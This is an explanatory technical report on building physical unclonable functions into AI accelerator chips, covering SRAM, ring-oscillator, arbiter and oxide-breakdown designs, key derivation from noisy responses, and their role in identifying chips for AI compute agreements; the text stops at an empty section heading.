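# Building physical unclonable functions into leading-edge AI accelerator chips

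## What a physical unclonable function is and why an AI accelerator might contain one

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation, so each chip produces its own repeatable string of bits. Even chips made from one design on the same machines differ slightly in the electrical behavior of their transistors, and a PUF turns some of those differences into zeros and ones. Engineers mostly use the string to derive a cryptographic key. *Physically Unclonable Functions* (Maes, 2012), a doctoral thesis from KU Leuven in Belgium, likens a PUF to a human fingerprint, which is present from birth and which no one can grow on a second person. A factory cannot deliberately make a second chip that produces the same bits, but anyone who learns the bits can copy them, just as a fingerprint can be copied from a surface someone has touched.

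The idea predates the name, and arms control was an early application. Maes describes tags for identifying strategic weapons under treaties. Each tag contained random particles that gave it its own pattern of reflected light. In 2001 Pappu defined the general concept, using small epoxy plates whose scattering particles produced a distinct speckle pattern under a laser. Soon afterward, Gassend and colleagues built the first silicon PUF, which the chip itself can measure. Silicon PUFs are the kind that could go into an AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running neural networks.

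### Where a chip's secret comes from

If an accelerator in a distant data center reports its serial number over a network, the number alone proves little about which chip sent it. Makers of advanced chips already tag them with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, according to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, but anyone who has seen a number can send it from a different chip. Moyer's *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs* sketches a commercial example in which a company saves money by loading IDs into its chips in an unsecured factory. When the chips start connecting over the internet, several report the same ID, and the company cannot tell which is genuine.

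The cryptographic remedy is to give the chip a secret that it uses but never sends. In a digital signature scheme, the secret is a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures it produces. The recipient sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the recipient checks the signature with the public key. An old signature can't be replayed because each check uses a new number. The check identifies the chip only if the private key exists in that chip and nowhere else.

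A mask is a patterned plate that prints one layer of a circuit onto the silicon wafer. Every chip of a given model comes from the same set of masks, so a secret drawn into the layout would be the same in all of them. A number that differs from chip to chip must either be written into each chip after printing or arise inside the chip. Maes calls these assigned and inherent identities.

Writing is the ordinary way. Most of the memory on a processor loses its contents when the power goes off, so a written secret needs one-time programmable memory, which comes in two common forms. An eFuse is a thin conductor that a strong current breaks. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage breaks it down and leaves a conducting path. Each one holds a bit, and neither change is reversible. Leading accelerators already work like this: Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,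 reports that the root of trust on Nvidia's H100 rests on keys fused into the chip at manufacture. (A root of trust is the small block on a chip that holds its first secrets and checks the first code it runs.)

When a factory loads the secret, a copy exists outside the chip, at least briefly, and whoever generates the secrets has to make sure that none repeats. A chip with its own random number generator can avoid this by generating its own secret and burning it into its fuses. But the fuses still hold the secret permanently, even with the power off. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) warns that attackers can extract keys from such non-volatile memory by reverse engineering or physical attack.

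A PUF's key does not have to be loaded onto the chip. *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024), written for Synopsys, which sells PUFs, also stresses that the key is not on the chip when the power is off. An attacker would have to capture the key while the chip is using it or measure the physical variation that produces it. The drawbacks are that the designer cannot choose the secret's value and that the PUF's output varies slightly each time it is read.

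### From a noisy reading to a key

The string of raw bits read from a PUF is its response. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of bits, but eight are enough to show the difficulty:

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Chip A, first reading | 1011 0010 |
| Chip A, later reading | 1011 0**1**10 |
| Chip B, first reading | 0110 1010 |

In an SRAM PUF, for instance, each bit is the value that an ordinary memory cell takes when the power comes on, and a few cells are so evenly balanced that their value can change from one power-up to the next. Here, chip A's sixth bit has flipped between readings. Its two readings are still much closer to each other than to chip B's, which is enough to tell the chips apart, but a key must be reproduced exactly. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) explains that a slight change to the input of a cryptographic function typically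 changes the output substantially, so a key with even one wrong bit won't work.

The usual solution has two phases. Enrollment is the first reading, which sets the root key, the stable secret from which the chip's other keys derive. The system also saves non-secret data, called helper data, at enrollment. Reconstruction is each later reading, which the chip corrects using the helper data to recover the same root key.

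A common method, which Maes describes as the code-offset construction, uses an error-correcting code. This is an agreed set of bit patterns that differ from one another in enough places that a few flipped bits do not turn one into another. A toy eight-bit code might have four patterns: 0000 0000, 0000 1111, 1111 0000 and 1111 1111. At enrollment the chip picks one at random, say 1111 0000, and compares it bit by bit with the chip's own response, 1011 0010, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 0100 0010, is the helper data.

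Months later, the chip powers up and reads 1011 0110. It compares this with the helper data in the same way and gets 1111 0100, which is not one of the four patterns. A majority vote within each half corrects this to 1111 0000. Comparing that with the helper data recovers the enrolled response, 1011 0010.

A hash function, which scrambles its input into an output of fixed length, then turns the corrected bits into the root key. *PUF for the Commons* (2023), which describes a PUF in operating-system software for small devices, uses the standard function SHA-256 for this step. The chip seldom needs to use the root key directly. It can combine the root key with different labels, such as one for signing and another for encrypting stored data, and hash each combination into a separate key. Someone who steals one of these keys cannot use it to work out the root key or the other keys. The root key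 can also encrypt a secret supplied from outside the chip, which is useful because the designer cannot choose what the PUF produces.

Helper data can be stored in ordinary flash memory or on a server, because knowing it is not enough to compute the key, though it does reveal some information about the response. In the toy case, an attacker who has 0100 0010 knows that the response is one of four strings, one for each pattern, rather than one of 256, so its secrecy falls from eight bits to two. Maes gives the general rule that, with a code of 2^k patterns, each n bits long, publishing the helper data reduces the secrecy of the response by at most n − k bits. Designers therefore start with a response much longer than the key requires. According to Bijnens and van der Leest, one kilobyte of SRAM, about 8,000 cells, is enough for a 256-bit key.

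Even if the helper data is public, it has to stay intact, because any change to it can prevent the chip from reconstructing its secret. Enrollment needs more protection, and *PUF for the Commons* requires a trusted environment for it. The paper allows either the chip to compute its own helper data or a trusted outside party to compute it from the chip's raw response. Using an outside party reveals the secret to someone other than the chip, which removes the PUF's main advantage over a factory-loaded key.

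### One key or many answers

Some PUFs take inputs, called challenges, and give a different response to each. Such a circuit can prove its identity without any key. Before the chip ships, the verifier tries many challenges and records the responses. Later, the verifier repeats one of those challenges and checks that the chip's response is close enough to the recorded one. This is secure only if an attacker who has watched many exchanges still cannot predict the next response. Researchers call these circuits strong PUFs, and call PUFs with few challenges, or only one, weak. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), the international standard on PUF security requirements, replaces these terms with "extensive" and "confined", partly because "weak" is misleading for a circuit that may work well as the source of a key.

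PUFs that answer challenges have a poor record against machine learning. Maes tested arbiter PUFs, in which the challenge sets the route of two racing signals and the response bit depends on which arrives first. A model trained on about 500 answers from a real chip predicted new ones with roughly 90 percent accuracy. With about 5,000 answers it reached 97 percent, which was about as high as possible because the circuit's own answers to the same challenge differed about 3 percent of the time. Combining two arbiters slowed the attack, but the model still reached nearly 90 percent with 9,000 answers. Maes left open whether anyone could build a practical silicon PUF with strong guarantees against such attacks.

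Key generation is better suited to identifying accelerators than a table of challenges and answers. The table must be kept secret, because anyone who holds it can imitate the chip. If the PUF instead produces a single root key for a standard signature scheme, the verifier holds only a public key. Governments that do not trust each other can then each keep a copy of the public key without being able to forge the chip's answers.

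### How to judge a response

Measurements of PUFs lean on one simple quantity, the fractional Hamming distance, which is the share of positions in which two strings of equal length differ. For responses Y and Y′ of n bits,

FHD(Y, Y′) = (number of positions i where Yᵢ ≠ Y′ᵢ) / n

It gives the bit error rate, the share of bits that have changed, when applied to an enrolled response and a later reading from the same chip. Papers also call this the within-class or intra-chip distance. For chip A it is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, and the ideal is zero. An error rate is hard to interpret without the conditions of the later reading, since a chip enrolled at room temperature usually shows more errors when hot or cold.

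The same formula, applied to two different chips, measures how distinct they are. The ideal is 50 percent, which is the figure for chips A and B. A higher figure would be no better, because if two chips differed in every position, reading one would reveal the other. The distance between chips needs to be well above the distance within a chip. From measurements on 192 test chips, Maes conservatively estimated 7.8 percent within a chip and 48.7 percent between chips for SRAM PUFs. For another memory circuit, the latch PUF, the estimates were 26.3 and 30.8 percent, so close together that with 64-bit responses more than one identification in ten would have failed.

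Bias is a tendency of the bits toward 0 or toward 1, which makes a response easier to guess. Min-entropy measures how hard guessing is. If the most likely value of a response has probability p, the response has −log₂ p bits of min-entropy. A perfectly balanced bit has one bit of min-entropy, and a bit that comes out as 1 on 60 percent of chips has 0.74. Comparing chips can miss this loss, because two chips whose bits all have this bias still differ in 48 percent of positions on average, close to the ideal 50 percent. Yet eight such bits, even if independent, hold only 5.9 bits of min-entropy. The toy helper data can disclose six, so there is no longer a guarantee that any secrecy remains. Many designs need a step that evens out the bias, and ISO/IEC includes one as an optional stage. Min-entropy also falls when bits depend on one another, which a count of zeros and ones does not reveal.

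### What an accelerator's designer can use

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, such as "5 nanometers", no longer matches any single dimension on the chip. A company designing an accelerator normally uses the foundry's fixed sequence of masks and materials for that node. A PUF can be made from standard transistors without changing this process, but one that needs an additional mask or a new material requires the foundry to change it.

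The designer will probably license the PUF rather than draw it from scratch. Chip companies license ready-made circuit designs, which the industry calls IP, short for intellectual property. Soft IP is code that design tools can turn into a circuit for any process. A hard macro is a finished layout for a single process, and its vendor has to redo the layout for each new node. Synopsys delivers the logic around its SRAM PUF as code, and Bijnens and van der Leest say that it adapts readily to any technology. Their claim is about how easily the design moves to a new process, and the behavior of the memory cells there still has to be measured.

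### Why verification proposals want a per-chip identity

Proposals for verifying rules on AI compute, the processing power behind AI systems, generally begin with knowing which chips exist and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed international agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and six included tracking of chip production. A basic registry can use the numbers that chips already carry, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates one as feasible in under a year, but someone must then read the numbers in person or trust the owner. A chip with its own key can be identified remotely, and the same key can support further claims, such as the signed statements about a chip's use in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) or the workload certificates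 in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). These methods fail if two chips share a key, because a chip in a declared data center could then pass a check meant for one hidden elsewhere. Ansari mentions PUFs as a possible way to identify the chips in a registry, but says their security and feasibility need more research.

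## PUFs made from ordinary transistors

An accelerator already contains a lot of SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that keeps data close to the arithmetic units. An SRAM PUF reads part of that memory just after power-on, before software writes to it. The other PUFs that can be made in an unmodified logic process need dedicated circuits. These circuits contain structures designed to behave identically, but small manufacturing differences make one slightly stronger or faster than another.

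### How a memory cell gets its first value

The usual SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. In each inverter, a pull-up transistor connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is low, and a pull-down transistor connects it to ground when the input is high. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the cell can hold either a 1, with the left output high and the right low, or a 0, with the reverse. The other two transistors connect the cell to the rest of the memory for reading and writing, and they stay off during power-up.

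The first value depends mainly on threshold voltages. A transistor's threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which it starts to conduct.

1. With the power off, both outputs are at 0 volts.
2. The supply voltage rises. Both inverters have a low input, so both pull-up transistors begin to conduct and the two outputs rise together. The cell does not yet hold a value.
3. One pull-up transistor has a slightly lower threshold and conducts a little earlier, so its output moves ahead.
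4. The higher output weakens the opposite pull-up transistor and strengthens the opposite pull-down. The other output drops, which makes the first pull-up conduct harder still. The gap widens until one output reaches the full supply voltage and the other returns to zero.

Bijnens and van der Leest explain the outcome by the pull-up transistors alone, but the pull-downs contribute as well. Alheyasat, Torrens and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation during Design Phases of Suitable SRAM Cells for PUF Applications*, combined the two effects in a single number for a simulated 65-nanometer cell:

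M = 0.765 · ΔP − 0.235 · ΔN

ΔP is the difference in threshold voltage between the two pull-up transistors, and ΔN is the difference between the two pull-downs. The sign of M correctly predicted the start-up value whenever M was more than 0.05 volts from zero. A difference of 0.1 volts between the pull-ups alone gives an M of 0.077 volts, so the start-up value is predictable. The same difference between the pull-downs alone gives M a magnitude of only 0.024 volts, so the cell could start either way.

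In such a nearly balanced cell, electrical noise during power-up can determine the starting value. These cells are a problem for a PUF but useful for generating random numbers. *Randomness in Integrated Circuits with Applications in Device Identification* (Holcomb, 2007) used one memory to derive both an identity from the mismatch and random numbers from the noise.

### Strongly and weakly skewed cells

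Engineers call a cell skewed when it tends toward one start-up value. *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (Torrens, Alheyasat and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from a 65-nanometer memory of 16,384 cells, switched on and off 1,000 times. About 92 percent of the cells started with the same value more than roughly 90 percent of the time, and the other 8 percent had no clear tendency. Across all cells, an average of 4.5 percent of readings differed from the cell's usual value.

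There is no agreed cutoff between strong and weak cells. Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, count a cell as strongly skewed if it gives one value in more than 80 percent of readings. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) calls a cell strong only if it gives the same value in all 100 readings. A cell that starts as 1 in 85 percent of readings is strong by the first definition and weak by the second, so a reported percentage of strong cells is hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff used.

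Memory designers try to make a cell's two inverters as equal as possible, because a balanced cell stores data more dependably. Torrens and colleagues point out that the PUF instead needs the inverters to be mismatched. A company that uses the foundry's standard memory has to accept whatever mismatch the foundry failed to remove.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Most recent leading-edge chips use FinFETs, transistors in which current flows through a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped around three sides. Masoumian and colleagues trace the mismatch between FinFETs to differences in fin dimensions, the length of the channel that the current crosses, the thickness of the insulating oxide under the gate, and the gate's work function. The work function is the energy needed to pull an electron out of the gate metal, and any change in it directly shifts the threshold voltage.

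They simulated a 14-nanometer cell, assuming standard deviations of 4 percent in channel length, fin thickness and oxide thickness, and 1.3 percent in work function. For a metal with a work function of about 4.5 electronvolts, even a 1.3 percent change shifts the threshold voltage by roughly 0.06 volts.

Only differences within a cell matter here. If every fin on a wafer is slightly too tall, both inverters change in the same way, which favors neither. *Modeling Static Noise Margin for FinFET based SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats fin height as a global variation, and fin width and channel length as local variations, which can differ between neighboring transistors.

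Relative mismatch tends to grow as transistors shrink. If the edge of a gate wanders by one nanometer, that is 1.5 percent of a 65-nanometer channel but 5 percent of a 20-nanometer one. A small gate also covers fewer atoms and metal grains, so their irregularities average out less. For a transistor with a gate of width W and length L, engineers often use the rule

σ(ΔV) = A / √(W · L)

where σ(ΔV) is the standard deviation of the threshold difference between two matched transistors and A is a constant of the process. Halving both dimensions doubles the mismatch unless the foundry also lowers A. The move to FinFETs did lower it, because their channels need far fewer dopants, the impurity atoms whose random placement was a major source of mismatch in older flat transistors.

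The 2020 simulations measured the trend by comparing the noise needed to flip a stored 1 with the noise needed to flip a stored 0. The ratio of the two is one in a balanced cell. An extreme channel length changed the ratio by up to 3.84 percent in FinFET cells, compared with 1.4 percent in earlier work on flat 65-nanometer transistors. Going from 20 to 14 nanometers moved it a further 0.8 percent from balance. The study used public predictive transistor models instead of a foundry's own data, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size.

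More mismatch makes a PUF steadier only if noise does not grow as fast. Measurements in *Reliability analysis of FinFET based SRAM PUFs* showed that noise was still low at 16, 14 and 7 nanometers.

### Ring oscillators and arbiters

A PUF can compare the speed of two circuits instead of reading memory. In *PUFs*, Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues tested the two common versions of this design and three memory-based PUFs on 96 chips that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made in its 65-nanometer process. The comparison was unusually fair because all five types were on the same chips.

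A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters. The signal comes back inverted after each trip, so it never settles, and its frequency depends on how quickly the loop's transistors switch. The PUF runs two loops for a fixed time, counts the oscillations of each and outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which count is higher. Heat or a drop in supply voltage slows both loops, so much of the effect cancels when the counts are compared.

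The loops have to match in everything the designer controls. If routing software gave one loop longer wires, that loop would be slower on every chip, and the resulting bit would not help distinguish chips. Katzenbeisser and colleagues repeated a fixed oscillator layout 256 times in each PUF.

Those 256 loops form 32,640 pairs but supply far fewer independent bits. If loop A is faster than B and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C, so comparing them adds nothing. Comparing every pair gives only a ranking of the loops, which contains at most log₂(256!), or about 1,684 bits. Such dependence helps explain why *PUFs* (2012), the conference talk on the same chips, reported min-entropy below 2 percent of the response length, compared with more than 80 percent for SRAM.

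A designer can avoid the overlap by using each loop in only one pair, but then 256 loops yield just 128 bits. A 256-bit key needs at least 512 loops, plus the counters and extra loops for error correction. That makes the circuit larger than an SRAM PUF, and each loop draws power while it runs, but the chip can repeat the measurement at any time.

An arbiter PUF sends two signals along nominally equal paths to a small latch, which records which one arrives first. In the 65-nanometer chips, the paths ran through 64 switches, each of which passed the two signals straight ahead or crossed them over, depending on one bit of the challenge. One short chain can therefore take 2^64 different challenges, and it produces each response in a single pass. The circuit uses little area and power.

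The arbiter PUF also needs the most careful layout. Katzenbeisser and colleagues used symmetric, hand-drawn blocks for the switches, balanced the electrical load of the connecting wires and chose a latch that favored neither input, but min-entropy was still below 1 percent. This low entropy and the machine-learning attacks that Maes demonstrated make the arbiter PUF a poor source for an accelerator's root key.

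### Cells designed as PUFs

A designer can also build storage or amplifier circuits specifically for the PUF. The easiest are arrays of latches and flip-flops, which every foundry library includes as standard cells. These are small, ready-drawn circuits that design software arranges into a chip. On the 65-nanometer chips, the unpredictability of both types depended strongly on temperature, which might enable attacks, according to the 2012 talk. Synopsys sells a related design, the butterfly PUF, for FPGAs, which are chips whose logic the owner can reconfigure. On models that have no uninitialized SRAM available, it forms cross-coupled circuits from the configurable logic.

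A custom bistable cell works like the SRAM cell, but it can include a reset that forces both outputs to the same voltage and then releases them, so the cell can settle again without cutting power. Its two halves must be as symmetric as any other matched pair, including the wires around them.

Amplifier cells amplify the mismatch between inverters instead of making them compete. In a typical version, the first inverter produces a steady voltage equal to its switching threshold, the input level at which its output changes. A second inverter, designed to be identical, receives this voltage. It outputs a 0 if its threshold is slightly lower than the first inverter's and a 1 if it is slightly higher. Later stages amplify the result to a full logic level. The array also needs circuits to select and read the cells.

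One reason to build such cells is to reduce the need for error correction, which Bhargava and Mai, in *An Efficient Reliable PUF-Based Cryptographic Key Generator in 65nm CMOS*, criticize for its area, power and delay, and for the information it can leak. This saving may outweigh the cells' larger size. One published amplifier cell occupies 553F², where F is the process's smallest feature size, while an SRAM cell in an older planar process takes around 120F². The one kilobyte of SRAM used to generate a 256-bit key therefore takes as much area as about 1,800 amplifier cells, excluding the other circuits in both designs.

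Area and energy are unlikely to decide the choice of PUF on an accelerator. A 5-nanometer SRAM cell measures roughly 0.02 square micrometers, so a kilobyte of them covers less than 0.0002 square millimeters of a chip that may measure several hundred. A published 14-nanometer PUF cell uses 4 femtojoules per bit, or about a trillionth of a joule for 256 bits. The bigger drawback is engineering time, because a hand-drawn array is a hard macro that engineers must redo for every process.

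Synthesizable PUFs are meant to avoid that work by letting the usual design software place the PUF among the rest of the logic. The software does not preserve symmetry, so earlier designs lost randomness or stability. In *Synthesizable PUF Design with Library Characterization for Secure Storage in Edge Devices*, a paper for the DATE chip-design conference, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put the sensitive part inside one small cell. The software can move whole cells but does not rearrange the transistors inside them.

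The cell is a chain of inverters with two extra transistors that raise or lower the first inverter's switching threshold. The circuit reads each cell under both settings. If the output changes, the cell is too close to balance and the controller excludes it. In simulation, this removed less than 30 percent of the cells and left an error rate of several tens per million as voltage and temperature varied. The controller can also read each remaining cell three times and use the majority value.

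Lee and colleagues report that their PUF adds at most 5.72 percent to the area of a block that performs AES-256, a standard encryption method. The block grew from 0.493 to 0.521 square millimeters in a 65-nanometer layout. The increase of 0.028 square millimeters is more informative than the percentage, which would be smaller if the same PUF were added to a larger block or measured against a whole chip.

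Lee and colleagues drew the PUF cell themselves rather than taking it from the foundry's library, although the paper describes the design as built from a standard-cell library. They also prepared the files that let design software treat it like any other cell. Moving to 5 nanometers would mean drawing a new cell and preparing new files. The stability results come from simulation, so measurements on manufactured chips would still have to confirm them.

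### What the buyer of an SRAM PUF receives

A license for an SRAM PUF can cover just the controller, without any memory. According to Bijnens and van der Leest, Synopsys supplies the controller as either a digital circuit description or compiled software, with a driver and a model in the C programming language to help integrate it. The controller reads the memory's start-up values, corrects them and derives the keys. The hardware version connects to common on-chip buses and includes self-tests. The software version starts at about 6 kilobytes and can add a PUF to a finished product through a firmware update.

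The licensee provides the SRAM and somewhere to store the helper data. Foundries support SRAM through memory compilers, which generate a block of whatever size a customer requests. Katzenbeisser and colleagues used TSMC's compiler for their SRAM PUF. The chipmaker Microchip is one licensee, and its *SRAM Physically Unclonable Function (SRAM-PUF)* states that its FPGAs contain a controller from Intrinsic ID, a Dutch company that Synopsys acquired in 2024.

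Synopsys argues that the product works with any foundry and any node because SRAM is available from the first release of every process. This is a good argument that a new node will have the ordinary logic and memory the product needs, but it doesn't establish how strongly the new memory's cells are skewed or how independent they are of one another. Bijnens and van der Leest go further, writing that buyers need no time-consuming qualification or chip testing and that a cell's tendency does not depend on its location.

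Torrens and colleagues found no location pattern at 65 nanometers. But Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, several of whom worked at Intrinsic ID, found stripes in newer memories (*Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns*, 2023). In a 7-nanometer chip from Xilinx, the start-up values leaned toward 1 in one group of 32 columns and toward 0 in the next. The share of ones differed from half by up to about 8 percentage points, and the stripes grew clearer as the chip warmed from 0 to 45 °C. A 14-nanometer NXP chip had a similar pattern, with groups of 64 columns.

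The opposite biases nearly cancel over the whole memory, so a count of ones would not reveal them, but an attacker who knows the layout would notice them. A cell that starts as 1 with 58 percent probability has 0.79 bits of min-entropy instead of one.

Masoumian and colleagues attribute the stripes to the power lines. The two inverters in a cell draw current through different wires, and if one wire has more resistance or capacitance, its inverter starts late. Memory layouts alternate normal and mirrored cells, which reverses the bias. Simulations reproduced the trend, but the researchers had tuned the wire values to fit the measurements and did not know the memories' internal layout. Whatever the exact cause, a designer can compensate for bias of this size by using more cells, but has to measure the particular memory to know how many.

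### Getting a clean start-up reading

The PUF needs memory that nothing has written to since power-up. Many chips clear or test their SRAM as they start, which would replace the PUF's response with a fixed pattern. The simplest precaution is to give the PUF a separate block of SRAM. In Microchip's SAMA7D65 processor, the PUF has its own 4 kilobytes of SRAM and a dedicated power switch. The block still needs testing, and Microchip's *PUF SRAM Test* describes a check that preserves the start-up values. If the check finds a defect, the controller rejects all operations, according to Microchip's *PUF Operations*.

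The supply voltage should also rise in a controlled way. Microchip's *PUFSRAM Domain Control Register* describes turning on a high-impedance switch first to limit the current, then connecting the full supply through a low-impedance switch after 20 to 80 microseconds. The 2023 simulations suggest this helps because a faster rise strengthened the stripes. In the 2025 simulations, which covered rise times between 1 and 50 microseconds, slower rises produced slightly fewer errors. The researchers could not test this on their real chips because they could not control the rise time.

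Before a new reading, the power has to stay off long enough for the cells to lose their old contents. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) describes a test that uses this delay to find cells with a strong skew toward 0. The test writes a 1 to every cell, cuts the power briefly and checks which cells come back as 0. According to the survey, start-up values normally can't be read while the chip is running. An accelerator that runs for months between restarts must therefore keep its root key in protected working memory or be able to switch the PUF's memory off and on separately.

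## PUFs that need high voltage, extra materials or special packaging

SRAM cells, ring oscillators and amplifier cells all derive their bits from small differences between nearly identical parts, and the smallest differences cause the errors. Several other PUFs rely on a large, permanent physical difference, such as an insulator that leaks or a connection that failed to form. Their bits are more stable, but making them requires high voltage, extra materials or special packaging.

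Oxide-breakdown and via PUFs can be made with a standard manufacturing process, but an oxide-breakdown PUF needs a high voltage to program it afterwards, and a via PUF needs the foundry to accept a layout that violates its design rules. PUFs in resistive or magnetic memory need materials that a standard logic process lacks. Coatings, enclosures and optical PUFs sit outside the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, so they need special packaging.

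| PUF type | Extra masks | Programming voltage | Redesign for each node | Most advanced node shown in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide breakdown | None | High (5 V for one 22 nm antifuse memory) | New hard macro | 28 nm in a research paper; TSMC's N4P, of the 5 nm family, in a vendor's announcement |
| Via or contact | None | None | New hole size and new rule exception | 28 nm |
| Resistive memory (ReRAM) | Yes, for the added layers | None in the 2020 design | Needs a foundry that offers the memory | 250 nm wiring |
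| Coating, enclosure, optical | None for the outside part | None | Follows the package more than the node | Not tied to a node |

### Breaking an oxide on purpose

A very thin insulator, the gate oxide, separates a transistor's gate from the silicon. Too much voltage across the oxide eventually damages it, allowing current to leak through. Antifuse memory uses this damage to store chosen data, while an oxide-breakdown PUF uses it to generate random bits.

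*Quantum Tunneling PUF* (Chuang, 2024) describes the process in NeoPUF, a commercial design from the Taiwanese company eMemory. Chuang works for eMemory's subsidiary PUFsecurity, which published the book. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF*, by Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues at KU Leuven and the Belgian research center imec, gives a matching account of the principle from outside the company.

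1. Each cell has two identical transistors side by side. The programming circuit puts the same high voltage on both gates.
2. The voltage breaks chemical bonds in the two oxides at random places. The resulting defects, called traps, make it easier for electrons to tunnel through.
3. In one of the oxides, a few traps happen to fall close enough together to form a path from one side to the other. Current rushes through and heats the spot, which creates more traps there and widens the path.
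4. The extra current lowers the voltage across the pair. The other oxide no longer receives enough stress to fail.
5. From then on, a normal low voltage is enough to read the cell. The broken transistor leaks and the intact one barely does, so the position of the leak gives a 0 or a 1.

The circuit also limits the current in step 3. Without a limit, the path would grow into nearly a short circuit (hard breakdown). The limit stops the growth earlier, at soft breakdown, which leaves a smaller and less visible defect.

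Occasionally both oxides in a cell fail. Chuang puts the rate for NeoPUF at fewer than five cells per million. A circuit that compared the two leakage currents might then give a different answer on each reading. NeoPUF instead measures only one of the transistors and compares its current with a fixed reference, so a cell with both oxides broken always reads as 0. This biases the output toward 0, but by too little to matter.

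Manufacturing variation plays a smaller part here than in an SRAM cell. Even two identical oxides would fail at different times, because the traps form at random while the voltage is on. If someone could undo the programming and repeat it on the same chip, many bits would probably change. The design therefore fits the usual definition of a PUF only loosely, and it partly resembles a random number generator that writes its output into antifuses. The main difference is that the PUF's value forms inside the cells and never travels to them along a wire.

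Like a blown fuse, a broken oxide stays broken when the power is off, so the argument that the key is absent from an unpowered chip does not apply here either. Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal which oxides have failed, contrary to earlier claims.

### How often the bits come out wrong

Broken and unbroken gates differ in resistance by orders of magnitude, so noise rarely affects the reading. Chuang reports no errors in NeoPUF test chips between −40 and 175 °C, and none after 1,000 hours of accelerated aging. The aging test raised the core supply to 1.7 volts, which suggests the chips were made on an older process, since leading-edge logic runs below 1 volt.

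Before joining the company, Chuang led work on a related academic design with colleagues at imec and KU Leuven. *A Physically Unclonable Function Using Soft Oxide Breakdown Featuring 0% Native BER* (2019) presents measurements from 40-nanometer chips. Native BER is the bit error rate before any error correction. The researchers read 10,000 cells 10,000 times each and found no errors at supply voltages of 1 volt and above. However, the nominal supply of that process is 0.9 volts, and the bits grew less stable at lower voltages and higher temperatures. This was partly because less conductive cells give the sense amplifiers a weaker signal, which increases the effect of the amplifiers' own small imbalance.

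The 100 million readings also provide less evidence about rare bad cells than their number suggests, because rereading a good cell cannot reveal a bad one elsewhere. With no bad cells among 10,000, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. At that share, about 7 percent of chips would have at least one unstable bit in a 256-bit key. The result is strong evidence that such a PUF needs far less error correction than an SRAM PUF, but weaker evidence that a product shipping in the millions needs none.

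Wang, Yona and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown*, tested 99 chips made in a 65-nanometer process. Their voltage-stressed cells had an error rate of 0.12 percent under the worst conditions. This is far below the several percent typical of SRAM, but about a quarter of 256-bit readings would still contain at least one error. Wang and colleagues propose taking a majority vote over several readings. If the errors are independent, voting over three readings would leave an error in roughly one 256-bit result out of 900.

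The same chips contained a version that needs no programming voltage. Factories etch metal wiring with a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and the wiring can collect enough charge to break the oxide of a transistor connected to it. The researchers used this damage as their source of randomness and obtained completely stable bits. Foundries normally limit how much metal a designer may attach to a gate to prevent such damage, so a PUF that depends on it conflicts with those limits.

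### Why every node needs a new high-voltage circuit

An oxide-breakdown PUF has to destroy one transistor with a voltage that the surrounding transistors must survive. An antifuse memory on a 22-nanometer FinFET process needs up to 5 volts to program, while the logic on a leading-edge chip uses less than 1 volt. A charge pump usually supplies the high voltage. It is a circuit that raises voltage in steps by shifting charge between capacitors. The NeoPUF array also has a decoder that can deliver the high voltage to selected cells.

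Shrinking the transistors makes this harder, as an eMemory article on Design & Reuse, a catalog site for licensed chip designs, explains for TSMC's N5 and N4 processes. Gate insulators are thinner on these processes, so the charge pump is less able to withstand the voltages that earlier pumps could handle. Its transistors must be larger to last, which enlarges the whole block. High voltage also causes leakage around the edge of the gate and, in short transistors, lets current pass under the gate even when the transistor is off. Some earlier pumps used transistors with a thicker oxide, but those transistors may not suit a process tuned for speed.

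eMemory's answer is a voltage divider inside each memory cell, which spreads the voltage so that no single part bears all of it. TSMC took another route for its own 5-nanometer antifuse memory. TSMC's *Memory*, a research page, describes a "bootstrap" scheme for generating the high voltage. Two teams working on the same generation thus arrived at different circuits, and neither could simply shrink an old one.

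This is why the PUF is supplied as a hard macro. *Solving Chip Security's Weakest Link*, a PUFsecurity presentation (Chou, 2021), describes the company's root of trust as a process-dependent hard macro containing the PUF, antifuse memory, random number source and tamper protection, plus process-independent soft IP for encryption and hashing.

Chuang writes that NeoPUF "migrates well to all process technologies". That is plausible for the physical effect, since every logic transistor has an oxide that can fail, but the circuits that deliver the voltage still need a new layout, test chips and reliability tests at each node. eMemory (2024) announced that its antifuse memory with a built-in PUF had qualified on N4P without additional masks. Design & Reuse later carried eMemory's announcement that the antifuse memory itself had qualified on the 3-nanometer process N3P.

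### Connections that form by chance

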